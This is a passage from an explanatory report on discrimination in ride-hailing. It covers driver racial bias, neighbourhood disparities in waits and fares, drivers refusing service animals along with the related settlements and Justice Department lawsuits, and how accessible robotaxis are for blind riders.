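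In Lambin and Palikot's simulations, more precise reviews cut the gap in expected profit over a driver's time on the platform from €32.7 to €26.0, while correcting passengers' beliefs from the start cut it to €16.9. Extra precision helps only when the detail reflects performance, so this result is consistent with the benefits of a cruder scale. Lambin and Palikot treat the remaining difference of about a tenth of a star as a real difference in quality. But a gap of similar size on the home-services platform vanished when the scale changed, so part of BlaBlaCar's gap may also be due to bias among raters.

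### Finding another driver quickly

Rematching reduces the harm a driver's prejudice does without changing the prejudice. In *Ride-hailing technology mitigates effects of driver racial discrimination*, Cobb, Mohan and colleagues (2024) investigated why audits found large racial gaps in cancellations but hardly any in waiting times. They simulated ride-hailing in Chicago, which publishes unusually detailed trip records. *Equity Effects of Rare Events on Transportation Network Company and Transit Riders* (Nock, Harper and colleagues, 2023), a preliminary account of the project, explains how the simulation worked at that stage.

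1. The model starts with a day of real trips. The city publishes only the quarter-hour and the general area in which each trip began, so the model picks a minute and a street corner at random.
2. Each passenger needs a race, which the records do not contain. The model uses a travel survey to guess whether the trip began or ended at home, and then draws a race according to the make-up of the home area.
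3. Drivers appear when too many passengers are waiting. Idle drivers head for the nearest of the five busiest areas, and most go offline once they have earned enough for the day.
4. Every eight seconds, the model matches waiting passengers with free drivers up to 5 kilometres away, or 10 if none is closer. It takes account of distance, the driver's earnings and how long the passenger has waited.
5. A biased driver rejects every Black passenger. The passenger goes back into the pool for the next round, and the model does not offer that passenger to the same driver again.

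Only biased drivers cancel in the model, so the researchers could infer the share of biased drivers from the cancellation rate. They raised that share until drivers cancelled about 5.1 percent of Black passengers' requests, which matched the size of the gap in Boston. At that point, about 3.3 percent of drivers were biased.

Fewer than five biased drivers in a hundred can produce five cancellations in a hundred requests, because a driver who rejects someone is still free eight seconds later, often in the same neighbourhood, and so probably comes up for matching more often than other drivers. The estimate that 3.3 percent of drivers are biased is a minimum, since some drivers may refuse Black passengers only some of the time. It is also uncertain because it relies on the small Boston audit.

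In the preliminary runs, these biased drivers lengthened Black passengers' average wait by at most about three seconds on each of three simulated days. In the final paper, the average effect was under a minute, about a tenth of what audits found for taxis. The delay is short because the app finds a replacement quickly and gives priority to people who have already waited a long time. When Nock and colleagues made more spare cars available, the overall gap between Black and white passengers' waits fell from 9 to 6 percent.

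An instant rejection delays the passenger less than most real ones, since the Washington drivers who cancelled had kept the ride for nearly two minutes. But the average wait would hardly change even if each refusal delayed the passenger much longer. Four extra cancellations per hundred requests, at five minutes each, would add only 12 seconds to it.

The extra 12 seconds is an average over 100 passengers, of whom 96 lose no time and four lose five minutes, which may be enough to miss a train or a hospital appointment. Someone who takes two rides every working day, or about 500 a year, would face 20 extra cancellations a year. At the Boston rates, and if drivers decide independently, two drivers in a row would cancel on about one request in 100 under a Black-sounding name and one in 400 under a white-sounding name.

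The average also doesn't measure the insult of being turned down. Still, rematching has removed most of the time lost by passengers whom a few drivers avoid because of race. Jeremy Michalek, who led the Chicago study, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Ride-Hailing Apps Mitigate Impact of Racial Discrimination* that the technology "is mitigating a social issue, which is pretty rare".

### Longer waits without biased drivers

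When Cobb and colleagues took the biased drivers out of the simulation, Black passengers in Chicago still waited about 50 percent longer than white passengers. This was because many Black residents live on the South Side, far from the busy areas around downtown where drivers find most of their work. Carnegie Mellon University traces this housing pattern partly to redlining, the former practice of denying mortgages and other services to people in Black neighbourhoods. Cobb and colleagues estimate that giving Black passengers the same waits as white passengers would save time worth $4.2 million to $7.0 million a year.

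Chicago is an extreme case of segregation. Black residents make up an average of 86 percent of the population in its majority-Black areas and 10 percent elsewhere. The results might differ considerably in a less segregated city, and Lyft's records from Los Angeles showed no sign that majority-Black neighbourhoods got less service.

The 50 percent figure also seems to depend on how the model works. In the preliminary runs without biased drivers, the gap was only 6 to 9 percent on the three main days and at most about 15 percent on others. Those runs placed new drivers at random street corners across the city, and the researchers planned to use drivers' home postcodes instead. Changing where drivers start could account for some of the increase to 50 percent.

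Data from the apps also support this. The Center for Neighborhood Technology (CNT) collected Uber's and Lyft's predicted waits across Chicago for nine days in February 2019. According to CNT's *Is Ridehailing Equitably Available Across Chicago?*, predicted waits were much longer on the Far South Side than on the North Side, and Black and Hispanic residents could expect longer waits at home than white residents. The disparities were the largest among the ten cities CNT studied, and they persisted among households with incomes above twice the poverty line. However, predicted waits may differ from actual waits, and Nock and colleagues note that Uber's former chief executive admitted that the company's figures were wrong.

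CNT found that plenty of drivers live on the South Side, so a shortage of local drivers does not seem to explain the long waits. Presumably many of them work in busier areas. CNT describes a loop in which long waits discourage people from requesting rides, and fewer requests give drivers less reason to stay nearby.

This can happen without any driver treating anyone worse because of race. Sending a nearby car is a sensible rule that applies to everyone, but it gives worse service to people in neighbourhoods with few cars. A company could change the outcome by paying drivers to wait in those neighbourhoods. Many cities require taxi companies to serve every area regardless of demand, and Nock and colleagues argue that a meaningful racial gap in waits would be a strong reason to regulate ride-hailing similarly.

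### Fares in different neighbourhoods

Ride-hailing companies can also attract drivers to a neighbourhood by raising fares there, which saves passengers time but costs them more. Pandey and Caliskan (2020), in *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms*, looked for racial differences in what Chicago passengers paid, using records of more than 100 million trips between November 2018 and December 2019. The records do not identify passengers' race, so Pandey and Caliskan matched pickup and drop-off points to census data on the people who live nearby.

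They then compared fares per mile between groups of neighbourhoods, using a standard measure called Cohen's *d*:

$$d = \frac{\text{average fare per mile in group A} - \text{average fare per mile in group B}}{\text{standard deviation of fares per mile}}$$

With so many trips, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant, so it is useful to measure the size of the difference. Pandey and Caliskan combined the results from different neighbourhoods using a method from meta-analysis, which normally pools separate studies.

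Block Club Chicago (2020) reported that fares per mile were higher for trips ending in neighbourhoods with a large share of non-white residents. Passengers also paid more for pickups in areas with expensive homes, so higher fares were not limited to poorer places. According to GW Today's *Rideshare Users Pay More in Low-Income and Minority Neighborhoods*, speed and demand affected prices most, but the make-up of the neighbourhood still had a statistically significant effect.

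Uber objected that the analysis might have missed other factors, such as land use, trip purpose and time of day. Lyft called the study "deeply flawed" and said that race played no part in its pricing. Pandey and Caliskan acknowledged that their findings were not direct evidence of cause, but maintained that they had measured an unintentional disparate impact. Such a gap would not settle a legal claim, and a company could argue that it needed higher fares to attract drivers.

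Fare per mile is an awkward measure because short trips tend to look expensive. A fare of $3 plus $1.50 a mile comes to $3.00 a mile over two miles but $1.80 a mile over ten. If trips to some neighbourhoods are shorter, their fares per mile will be higher even under identical pricing. Neighbourhood data also cannot show that Black passengers pay more than white passengers for the same ride. For one Chicago rider, fares seem to depend on where she is going. Jenny Lee, who works for an arts education nonprofit, told Block Club Chicago that she pays $20 to $30 for even short trips to schools on the South and West Sides, and about $12 near her home in Lakeview East.

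Price surges do not always fall on disadvantaged areas. In a separate preliminary analysis of Chicago trips in 2019, Nock and colleagues estimated that rain during the morning rush raised fares by up to 21 percent, with the largest increases just north of downtown, where the share of employed residents was highest. Fares farther out rose less or fell slightly. *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers’ Earning and Work Patterns* (2025) found that Chicago's fare structures changed between 2018 and 2023 and that drivers' earnings continued to differ between neighbourhoods.

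Because the pricing software is secret, *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) approximates it with a model trained on about 81 million ride-hailing trips. The model predicts fares from distance, duration, time and place, and Liu and colleagues used it to estimate what taxi passengers would have paid on an app. About 15 percent of the taxi trips would clearly have been cheaper on the app, and fewer than 1 percent clearly more expensive. However, the model's typical error was $5.35, which is too large to show which option was cheaper for most individual trips. The comparison also provides little evidence about race, and Liu and colleagues concluded that they lacked the data to separate discrimination from other influences on price.

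A cleaner test is to request the same trip for different people, as Mejia and Parker did in 2017. Quoted prices did not differ between their Black and white passengers, which is good evidence that the platform was not setting fares by name or picture on that route. But every trip ran from the same station to the same airport, so the test could not detect differences between neighbourhoods. To explain those differences, researchers would need to know how many drivers were available nearby when the app set each fare, and Chicago's public trip records do not include that.

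## Refusals of service animals and why the law has not stopped them

Rematching works well for passengers whom few drivers avoid. Blind passengers with guide dogs are worse off because many more drivers seem to refuse them, often after arriving. US law banned these refusals long before ride-hailing existed. Since 2014, riders and governments have tried lawsuits, settlements and undercover testing to make Uber and Lyft drivers obey it, with little visible success.

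### What the law requires of a ride-hailing company

Title III of the ADA covers private companies "primarily engaged in the business of transporting people". The Justice Department's *Complaint* (2025) against Uber lists the duties this places on the company. Uber must let service animals ride with their owners, help riders stow folding wheelchairs and walkers, and not charge extra because of a disability. It must train its personnel to treat disabled riders properly, and it must answer complaints promptly and give reasons. It must serve people whose appearance or involuntary behaviour might annoy others. In Las Vegas, a driver allegedly pulled away from Vincent Coleman, whose neurological condition affects his walking and speech, because she thought something might happen to him in her car.

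Karnowski (2026) reports in *How Alfred the service dog changes the rights of Lyft riders nationwide* that neither the law nor Uber's policy allows drivers to refuse a service dog because of an allergy, a fear of dogs or a religious objection. Some drivers ask for the dog's papers, but the United States has no national registry of service dogs.

These duties fall on the company, but it usually calls the drivers who refuse service animals independent contractors. In 2014, the Justice Department told a court that under federal regulations a company cannot "contract away" its duties, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Federation of the Blind of California v. Uber Technologies*. Uber has argued for much of the time since then that it only runs an app.

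### The settlement with the National Federation of the Blind

The National Federation of the Blind and several blind riders sued Uber in September 2014. They said that drivers had refused riders with service dogs and mistreated the dogs. The two sides settled in 2016 without Uber admitting to breaking any law.

Disability Rights Advocates' *Settlement Agreement and Release* required drivers to agree to carry service animals before they could use the app, and required Uber to email them reminders every three months with photographs of blind people and their guide dogs. Uber would dismiss a driver if the evidence showed that the driver had knowingly turned away a service animal even once. It would also dismiss any driver who received two plausible complaints, regardless of what the driver had known or intended. Riders would get a simpler complaint form, a refund of any cancellation charge and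 a report of what Uber had done in response.

Uber also agreed to share its complaint data and to pay the Federation $225,000 towards a programme of blind testers. A retired judge, Margaret Nagle, would monitor the agreement.

Between mid-February 2017 and the end of 2018, Uber received 11,295 complaints that drivers had refused riders because of service animals, or about 500 a month. The riders' lawyers published the figure in an open letter on LexBlog, *Dear Uber Riders Accompanied By Service Animals and Interested Parties* (2020). The monthly count fluctuated but did not materially decrease.

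Uber wanted to compare complaints with its total number of trips, so a steady number of complaints would look like progress if trips were increasing. The lawyers replied that many riders never complain, or get tired of complaining. Both arguments had merit, but complaints can also rise because complaining has become easier, which was one of the settlement's aims.

The lawyers proposed comparing how often drivers cancelled on three groups: riders in general, blind riders with service animals and blind riders without them. Comparing the two blind groups would show how much difference the animal made. This would be less controlled than an audit, but it could cover far more trips. Uber refused to disclose the figures.

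In 2020 the Federation asked the court to extend the settlement and add new duties. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the request in its *Order Denying Plaintiff's Motion to Extend the Court's Jurisdiction and Modify Settlement* (2020). Nagle had not recommended an extension or any changes, and the judge thought the Federation's own data suggested that discrimination had fallen, "albeit only slightly". The judge ruled only that the Federation had not shown that Uber failed to substantially comply, though the Congressional Research Service later wrote that the court had found Uber in "substantial compliance".

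The judge also noted that the Federation did not accuse Uber of breaking the agreement, only of letting discrimination continue. This exposed the settlement's main weakness, which was that it set no target for refusals. It required Uber to send emails, investigate complaints and dismiss certain drivers, and Uber could do all of this while drivers kept refusing riders with service animals.

### How often drivers refuse

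The best public counts come from volunteers who tested Lyft under a similar agreement. According to the National Federation of the Blind's *Lyft Testing—Year One* (2018), drivers refused 40 of 189 rides, or 21 percent. *Lyft Testing—Year Three* (2020) reports 119 refusals in 476 tests, or 25 percent. Those tests covered the whole country, but in the cities that the programme targeted, drivers refused 71 of 301 rides, or 24 percent. The small rise since the first year could easily be chance, and there is no sign of improvement.

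The Federation warns against treating these figures as refusal rates. Volunteers chose which rides to report, and someone who has been refused a ride has more reason to fill in a form than someone who has not. But the Federation also gave grants to state branches that produced a meaningful number of tests, which may have encouraged people to report ordinary rides too. In the first year, the monthly figure ranged from 4 to 41 percent. There was also no comparison group travelling without dogs.

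Some riders in the Justice Department's complaint have traveled both with and without a service dog, which allows a rough comparison that, like the Boston audit, holds the person constant. Julie Tamez, who is blind, had no guide dog between May 2023 and April 2025, and during that time no Uber driver arrived and then refused her. After she got a new dog, at least 12 drivers refused her in about five months. Ryan Honick also reports that drivers routinely refuse him when he travels with a service dog but not when he travels without one.

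These allegations come from people who had complained, so they are weak evidence about the average rider. But refusals that stop when the dog retires and resume when a new one arrives are hard to explain by anything other than the dog. A reasonable working estimate of the refusal rate for riders with service dogs is one in four, with a wide margin of error. That is well above the 10 percent of requests under Black-sounding names that Boston drivers cancelled.

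### Why refusals are hard to prove

A driver usually learns about a rider's service dog on arrival and can leave without giving the real reason. Lyft testers described a driver who correctly named the colour of the rider's shirt, then said he needed fuel and cancelled. Another looked straight at the rider, drove off and told Lyft he had a flat tyre.

Drivers also cancel on passengers without service animals, so one cancellation is weak evidence of discrimination. To dismiss a driver for knowingly refusing a dog, the company has to establish what the driver saw and why he left. Its main witness may be a blind passenger who could not see the car. Some testers had sighted companions who watched the refusal, but complained that Lyft ignored these witnesses or only warned the driver. In both years, testers also said that cancelled trips vanished from their ride history, which made the refusals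 harder to report.

The two-complaint rule avoids the question of what the driver knew, but it works slowly. Suppose a driver refuses every service dog, meets one rider with a service dog a year, and half of those riders complain. On average, he will receive his second complaint after four years, and he may well have stopped driving by then. A stricter rule would remove him sooner, but it would also remove more drivers who had a legitimate reason to refuse, such as a flat tyre.

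Some drivers seem to know that they risk little by refusing. One told a Lyft tester that the company would only warn him, and that he preferred a warning to having the dog in his car. Another tester reported refusals by at least four drivers in eight months, and Lyft had removed one of them. In the case against Uber, Linda MacLeod says that three drivers in a row refused her in November 2023 and that all three kept driving for Uber after she complained.

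Uber's remedy for a rider may even suit the driver. When Valerie Hyatt complained about the driver who had called her dog "filthy", Uber allegedly gave her $5 and promised not to match her with him again, which would spare him from carrying her dog in future. The Federation's settlement, which had barred Uber from blocking such matches automatically, had expired by then.

Educating drivers helps only those who do not know that they must take service animals. In 59 of the 119 refusals in the third year of Lyft tests, the rider had told the driver that the dog was a service animal. Some of those drivers may still not have known the rule, and a few drivers give way when someone explains it. Mary Wilson says one Uber driver in Washington relented only after she had called the police and at least 45 minutes had passed. Uber turned down a request from the riders' lawyers to translate its training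 material for drivers who speak little English, although this seems cheap to try.

Drivers who know the rule may still have a practical reason to break it. The settlement rightly stopped Uber from charging riders for dog hair, but unless the company pays for cleaning, drivers who obey the law bear a cost they could avoid by refusing the ride. The riders' lawyers asked Uber for more incentives for drivers who carry service animals, but Uber rejected that too.

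### The time lost at the kerb

Suppose that a car takes 5.6 minutes to arrive, the average for the apps in the Los Angeles audit, and that half of drivers refuse when they see the dog. If drivers decide independently, the rider will need two of them on average:

$$\text{average total wait} = \frac{5.6}{1-0.5} = 11.2 \text{ minutes}$$

The next table assumes that half of drivers refuse and that the app finds a replacement instantly, always 5.6 minutes away.

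| When the driver refuses | Time lost per refusal | Average total wait |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after accepting | None | 5.6 min |
| Two minutes after accepting | 2 min | 7.6 min |
| On arrival | 5.6 min | 11.2 min |

The apps in Los Angeles took an average of 18 seconds to find another driver, which would add only 0.3 minutes to each row. Faster software could therefore save hardly any of the time riders lose at the kerb. To shorten the wait, the company would have to get drivers to refuse earlier or less often.

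If one driver in four refuses on arrival, the average wait is about 7.5 minutes, but about one request in 256 would be refused four times in a row, and the fifth car would arrive after 28 minutes. Someone who takes 500 rides a year would go through this about twice a year. Tamez says it has happened to her. The calculation leaves out the time riders spend arguing with drivers, and the drivers who leave without cancelling.

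Riders have to allow for the possibility of a long delay. Ryan Dour adds half an hour to his expected travel time whenever he must use Uber, although the average delay in this example is under two minutes. Jason Ludwig, a veteran with a service dog, missed a flight after a driver in Virginia refused him, and he and his wife drove 16 hours home in a rental car. He says that he spent more than $1,000 on the lost airfare and the car, and that Uber offered him a $15 credit.

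### Telling the driver in advance

Some riders message the driver about the dog as soon as the app makes a match. Wilson does this so that a driver who will not take her can cancel before reaching her. Uber and Lyft have since added an option in their apps for riders to disclose that they are travelling with a service animal. Uber added its option after the Justice Department told the company it was under investigation.

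The obvious objection to advance notice is that it gives drivers an earlier and easier chance to refuse. A driver who might have relented when facing a blind person and a well-behaved dog can instead cancel from several streets away. Hyatt says that two drivers cancelled after she told them about her dog. She gave no warning for the third ride, and the driver turned out to be one of the same two. He let her in, apparently without noticing the dog, and then demanded that she get out.

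Notice can still save riders time even if it leads more drivers to break the law by refusing. In the example where one driver in four refuses on arrival, suppose notice made every unwilling driver cancel two minutes after accepting instead. The share who refused could then rise to 48 percent before the average wait became any longer.

The benefit disappears if drivers are slow to cancel. In Philadelphia in May 2025, four drivers in a row allegedly cancelled on Jeff Clark and his wife after he told them about his guide dog. The cancellations came between 9:17 and 9:34 pm, nearly six minutes apart on average, so the couple lost about as much time per refusal as they would have if refused at the kerb.

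Advance notice is more useful as evidence. If the app records that a driver received the message and then cancelled, the driver can no longer claim not to have known about the dog. An app could record the rider's disclosure but show it to the driver only on arrival. That would keep some of that evidence without inviting early cancellations, but it would bring back the long waits. Neither company has published refusal rates from before and after it introduced the feature. The Justice Department alleges only that discrimination at Uber has continued.

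Riders can also pay more for Uber Pet, a service for people travelling with animals. Honick and Clark sometimes do this to avoid refusals, which in effect makes them pay extra for having a disability. Uber could offer Uber Pet to riders with service dogs at the normal fare. That might get them rides more reliably, but they would wait longer than everyone else if few Uber Pet drivers were nearby. Several drivers have also told riders that service dogs belong only in Uber Pet cars, and the change could strengthen that belief.

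### Making the company answer for its drivers

A company has more reason to prevent refusals if it must pay for them. In 2021 a private arbitrator ordered Uber to pay Lisa Irving, a blind woman in the San Francisco area, about $1.1 million, most of it for legal costs. She had reported 14 refusals or cases of harassment. The arbitrator rejected Uber's argument that it was not responsible for independent contractors, but the award does not bind courts in other riders' cases.

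The Justice Department went further in September 2025, when it sued Uber over the treatment of disabled riders nationwide. It seeks $125 million for people who had complained, a court order to change Uber's practices, and civil penalties. The penalties could reach $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, according to the National Federation of the Blind's *United States Department of Justice Sues Uber for $125 Million*. The department alleges that Uber receives thousands of complaints of disability discrimination a year, trains drivers poorly and often fails to remove those who discriminate. Uber replied that it takes "decisive action" when it confirms a violation, including permanently closing the driver's account (Claims Journal, 2025).

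Uber asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to dismiss the case, and Magistrate Judge Sallie Kim refused on 5 March 2026. The court's *Order on Motion to Dismiss* (2026) deals with three grounds.

1. **Whether Uber is a transport company.** Uber described itself as a technology company whose apps connect people who want services with people who offer them. Kim replied that every court to consider this argument had rejected it. Uber cited rulings about hotel-booking websites and a car-sharing platform, but those concerned different laws, such as hotel taxes. The government had alleged that Uber controls where it operates, what passengers pay and which vehicles and drivers it allows, and this was enough to bring it under the ADA.

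2. **Whether there was a pattern of discrimination.** The government must show that discrimination was Uber's regular practice and more than a series of isolated events. Uber argued that the incidents were too few for a company with so many drivers. Kim noted that the law sets no minimum number. The complaint described repeated incidents involving 17 people, as well as Uber's handling of them, which was enough to suggest a pattern. Whether one exists is a question of fact for later.

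3. **Whether Uber can be liable without a pattern.** The government may also sue over discrimination that raises "an issue of general public importance", and Uber conceded that courts cannot review the government's judgement of importance. It argued instead that it was not responsible for what its drivers did. Kim found that the complaint described discriminatory practices by Uber itself. It also described enough control over drivers to make Uber vicariously liable, meaning legally responsible for their acts.

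At this stage the judge had to treat the government's allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish that Uber discriminated. Seventeen people are few compared with Uber's millions of passengers, and a trial will need better evidence of how common refusals are. The Justice Department's *United States' Opposition to Uber's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* (2026) says that Uber wanted the court to require statistical evidence before the case could proceed. Yet Uber had earlier refused to disclose how often its drivers cancelled on blind riders with and without service animals.

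A week later Minnesota announced a settlement with Lyft. The state's human rights agency had investigated drivers' refusals to carry Tori Andres, a blind student, and her guide dog, and concluded that Lyft was violating state law, Karnowski reports. Andres will receive $63,000, and the state will monitor Lyft for three years. Drivers across the country will see a warning that refusal is illegal if they try to cancel on a rider who has disclosed a service animal in the app. Lyft disputes the finding, blames any violations on independent drivers, and says the agreement only confirms what it was already doing.

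A warning shown when a driver cancels is better timed than a quarterly email, but it doesn't reach a driver who leaves without cancelling. James Rath, who is legally blind, says a Lyft driver at an airport refused his guide dog in June 2026 and drove away without cancelling. According to ABC News' *DOJ sues Lyft for allegedly discriminating against people with disabilities* (2026), Rath says Lyft followed up on his complaint only after he posted about the incident on social media, and then gave him a $10 credit.

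Rath's account is part of a lawsuit that the Justice Department (2026) filed against Lyft on 9 November. The suit seeks $53 million for riders who had complained, a civil penalty, and changes to Lyft's policies and training. The allegations closely resemble those against Uber, including cancellation fees charged to riders whom drivers had refused. Lyft disputes the allegations and says that it has long required drivers to accept service animals and folding mobility devices, and that drivers who break the rules can lose their accounts permanently.

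Lyft had already settled with the Justice Department in 2020 over drivers who refused folding wheelchairs and walkers. It paid $42,000 to four riders and a $40,000 penalty, and agreed to three years of monitoring, according to the Congressional Research Service. The new suit alleges that such refusals are still routine. Sums like these probably cost a large company less than closely policing its drivers would. Damages of $53 million or $125 million could make it worthwhile to pay drivers for cleaning up dog hair or to check which drivers cancel after learning about a dog.

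## What blind riders gain and lose when there is no driver

Lawsuits and warnings are meant to change how drivers respond to guide dogs. Many blind people want robotaxis because the cars have no drivers. Claire Stanley, who is legally blind and travels with a guide dog, directs advocacy at the American Council of the Blind. She told the New York Times, "When you don't have a driver, there's no driver to say no." The article also ran in The Star as *Blind Waymo users revel in the joy of riding alone*.

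Stanley told a hearing in Washington in July 2026 that she had lost count of the drivers who had turned her away. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *Robotaxis could be revolutionary for blind people* that another guide-dog user, Olivia Norman, estimated her own refusal rate with Uber and Lyft at about 50 percent, twice the one in four that the Lyft tests suggest. Kagan-Kans also cites an online survey from 2023 and 2024 in which 73 percent of ride-hailing users with guide dogs reported dropped trips, as did nearly half of those with canes or sighted guides. These figures count people who had lost trips and don't measure the share of trips lost, but they suggest that the dog is not the only reason drivers leave blind people behind.

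Riders also value being alone. Anna Zivarts, a low-vision writer who had long criticised self-driving cars, took a Waymo in Arizona expecting to hate it. *I Tried to Hate-Ride a Waymo. Turns Out, I Loved It* (Streetsblog USA, 2024) describes her relief at not having to explain her errand, act grateful or fend off a flirting driver. She had once reported a Lyft driver for harassing her and driving off the route. Her praise is more credible because she still thinks robotaxis will encourage sprawl and make life harder for people who cannot drive.

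### Waymo's ties to organisations of blind people

Much of the other praise comes from groups that work with Waymo. The American Council of the Blind and the National Federation of the Blind, the group that sued Uber and ran the Lyft tests, are both partners that give the company feedback. Waymo quotes two of the Federation's leaders on its website, one of whom expects the cars to be "a game changer".

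The LightHouse for the Blind and Visually Impaired in San Francisco is a partner too. Its chief executive, Sharon Giovinazzo, says in Waymo's *They’re Connecting People to Community* that drivers have left her at the side of the street because of her guide dog. In 2023 the LightHouse and more than a dozen other community groups urged California regulators to let Waymo charge for rides in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Disability advocates push for robotaxi expansion*.

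The New York Times reports that Waymo has given money to some of its partner organisations, which the article does not name, and has used blind riders' stories to counter bad publicity. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), filed with the California regulator, lists event sponsorships and free or discounted rides among the ways the company supports nonprofits.

These ties are a good reason to discount the partners' general enthusiasm. They hardly affect the central claim, because anyone can check that the driver's seat is empty, and the Federation's evidence about human drivers doesn't depend on Waymo. The greater risk is that the partners say too little publicly about problems.

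### Refusals by a company instead of a driver

The company still decides who and what may ride. In 2024 Waymo told riders that remote staff might call the car if an animal was not obviously a service animal. The staff would ask whether the rider needed it because of a disability and what it was trained to do. US disability rules allow both questions, and a phone call is much milder than being left at the kerb.

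Tesla's *Robotaxi Service Animal Policy* lets remote staff ask similar questions before the ride begins. It also allows only "small" service animals but doesn't define "small". Stanley's guide dog is a Labrador. Tesla may only mean animals that fit in the car, but on a strict reading the policy would exclude many guide dogs.

A company can also exclude the rider. Waymo's 2024 terms allowed it to suspend an account at any time without notice. Waymo has also been checking passengers' ages during rides, which has surprised plenty of adults, according to Motor1's *Woman Gets In A Waymo—Then The Car Starts Interrogating Her*. None of this is evidence that Waymo turns blind people away. But a suspended account or a badly worded rule excludes a rider from the whole fleet rather than from one driver's car.

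### From booking to the front door

Drivers who accept blind passengers often also help them, and a robotaxi has to replace that help. *Navigating Toward AI* (Heydarian, Whistler and Silverman, 2026) reports the best independent measure of how well robotaxis do this, an American Foundation for the Blind survey of 1,735 US adults conducted between July and October 2025. Among the 165 respondents who had ridden in a self-driving car, only 49 percent of the 35 blind or low-vision riders called the experience fully accessible, compared with 75 percent of sighted riders.

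That is 17 people out of 35, so the true share could plausibly be between a third and two thirds. The survey also mixes services. Of the 165 riders, 56 percent had used Waymo and 41 percent a self-driving Tesla, and many of those Teslas were probably private cars with someone at the wheel, because Tesla had only just launched its robotaxis. The survey doesn't give a comparable figure for rides with human drivers, which might be no better.

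*Designing for Dignity while Driving* (Ma, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on what blind passengers need. The team took 16 blind and low-vision people in Australia on 50-minute rides in a people carrier, whose human driver kept silent to imitate a driverless car. The participants discussed what they wanted to know as they travelled. The study is good evidence of these needs, but it doesn't show how often real robotaxis fail to meet them.

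#### Booking

A blind rider books a ride with a screen reader, which reads the app aloud. Waymo's app works with screen readers, according to Waymo's *Accessibility features*. Kevin Chao, a blind early adopter who has tried three services, rates Waymo "by far the best" and says Tesla's core functions are similar. When he used the app for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, he could not choose a pickup point on the map, according to Double Tap's *Blind User Reports Accessibility Gaps in Zoox Robotaxi*.

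Maps also cause trouble at drop-off. One blind rider in the foundation's survey had to place a pin on a map to mark the destination, and if that failed, the car might stop somewhere else. With a human driver, a rider can give a rough address and then say "the entrance next to the bakery". Booking is a more basic problem for people without a smartphone, and blind advocates asked for a way to book without one, according to Waymo's *Advocates share what people who are blind want from autonomous driving*.

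#### Finding the car

Zivarts cannot easily read number plates or tell car models apart. She has got into strangers' cars by mistake, and she often phones her driver for help. A driver can also spot a white cane and call out.

Waymo replaces this with walking directions that use speech and vibration, and with buttons that make the car play a melody or honk briefly. Ruben Brunt, who has a rare eye disorder, had trouble finding his Waymo in San Francisco until he pressed the melody button and followed the sound. A rider can also contact support staff, who have access to the vehicle's cameras, according to PAVE's *Meet the Inclusive Design Challenge Semifinalists*.

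One of the Australian participants thought a horn would not be enough, because it would stop after the second honk, when he would have only a rough idea of where it was coming from. A melody may solve that problem if the rider can hear it over the traffic.

Sound is less useful when the car stops in the wrong place. Waymo has a setting that makes the car pull up on the rider's side of the street, but the company warns that some riders may still have to walk for a few minutes. That is harder for a blind rider, who may have to cross a car park or an unfamiliar junction, and the car may not wait. In *Never Mind Peace, Give Waymo A Chance* (2026), a MediaPost writer describes a trip in October 2026 when she could not work out where the app was sending her party. By the time they realised the car was inside a car park, it had pulled away.

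#### Getting in

Drivers can tell blind riders which door is open or warn them of a pole beside it. Without that help, features that sighted people find convenient can be dangerous. One Australian participant feared that an automatic door would open into him, or that he would walk into it expecting it to be closed.

Lucy Greco, a blind accessibility expert with a guide dog, tried a driverless Zoox in Las Vegas. The car often stopped several feet from the pavement and had no grab bar. Inside, no voice told her where to sit or how to start the ride, which required pressing a button on a screen. The only braille was on the emergency call button, and when she touched it to read it, she called the emergency staff. *Zoox, accessibility, and the curb* describes her experience on the blog of Evinced, an accessibility company. Zoox's owner, Amazon, is an Evinced customer, so Evinced had little reason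 to exaggerate the faults. Greco still thought driverless cars removed her biggest problem with ride-hailing, drivers refusing her dog.

Guide dogs seem to cope with driverless cars. Stanley's dog naps on the floor as she would in any other car. *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (2025) describes an online post from a Waymo rider whose service dog at first seemed uneasy without a visible driver.

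#### Changing the destination or asking what happened

A passenger can tell a human driver to stop at a pharmacy or ask why the car has braked. Waymo now lets riders change the pickup or drop-off point during a trip, contact support staff by phone, by text or through the car's screen, and choose among three levels of spoken announcements. The screens in Chao's Zoox did not work with a screen reader, so he needed a sighted person to operate everything.

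The Australian participants wanted explanations for sudden braking and a say in detours. But several disliked the idea of constant commentary, and one said that hearing about things he couldn't see or act on was almost like mockery. *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments* (2026) found that simple explanations can help passengers with and without visual impairments, but recommends letting them turn the sound off. It concludes that the main barrier for blind people is the lack of suitable ways to interact with the car, not the automation. If so, better design can remove much of the disadvantage without bringing back a driver.

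A breakdown is harder to design for. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped in the road with their hazard lights flashing. A sighted passenger could look around and decide whether to get out, but a blind passenger would have to rely on remote staff, who may be dealing with many stranded cars at once.

#### Being set down and finding the door

Blind passengers often rely on the driver to tell them what is around the car before they get out, according to *Rethinking Accessible Prototyping Methods for Blind and Visually Impaired Passengers* (2025). One rider in the foundation's survey wanted "some way of ensuring it was safe to get out". Researchers are working on this. *Light My Way* (2025), for instance, presents an interface to help visually impaired people leave automated cars.

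Stopping in the wrong place is the more common complaint. Another rider in the survey had been dropped off far from the destination "more times than I can count", and said that giving feedback had changed nothing. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues that software that chooses better stopping points is not enough, because passengers also need to be able to tell the car to move. Waymo partly meets this need by letting riders adjust the drop-off point, but this only helps if the rider knows that the car is in the wrong place.

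A helpful driver might walk a blind passenger to the entrance. Waymo offers walking directions to the destination, and its support staff can guide riders by phone. Once the car drives off, however, staff can no longer use its cameras to see what is in front of the rider. The walking directions may also lead to an address without identifying the right door.

Blind riders could never count on help from drivers, and a driver who refuses a guide dog doesn't help its owner to the door either. But the riders who gain from removing the driver are partly different from those who lose. Riders with guide dogs gain most, because drivers refuse them so often. A rider with a cane who usually gets a helpful driver may lose more than she gains. Only one of the 16 Australian participants brought a guide dog.

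### Prices, waits and coverage

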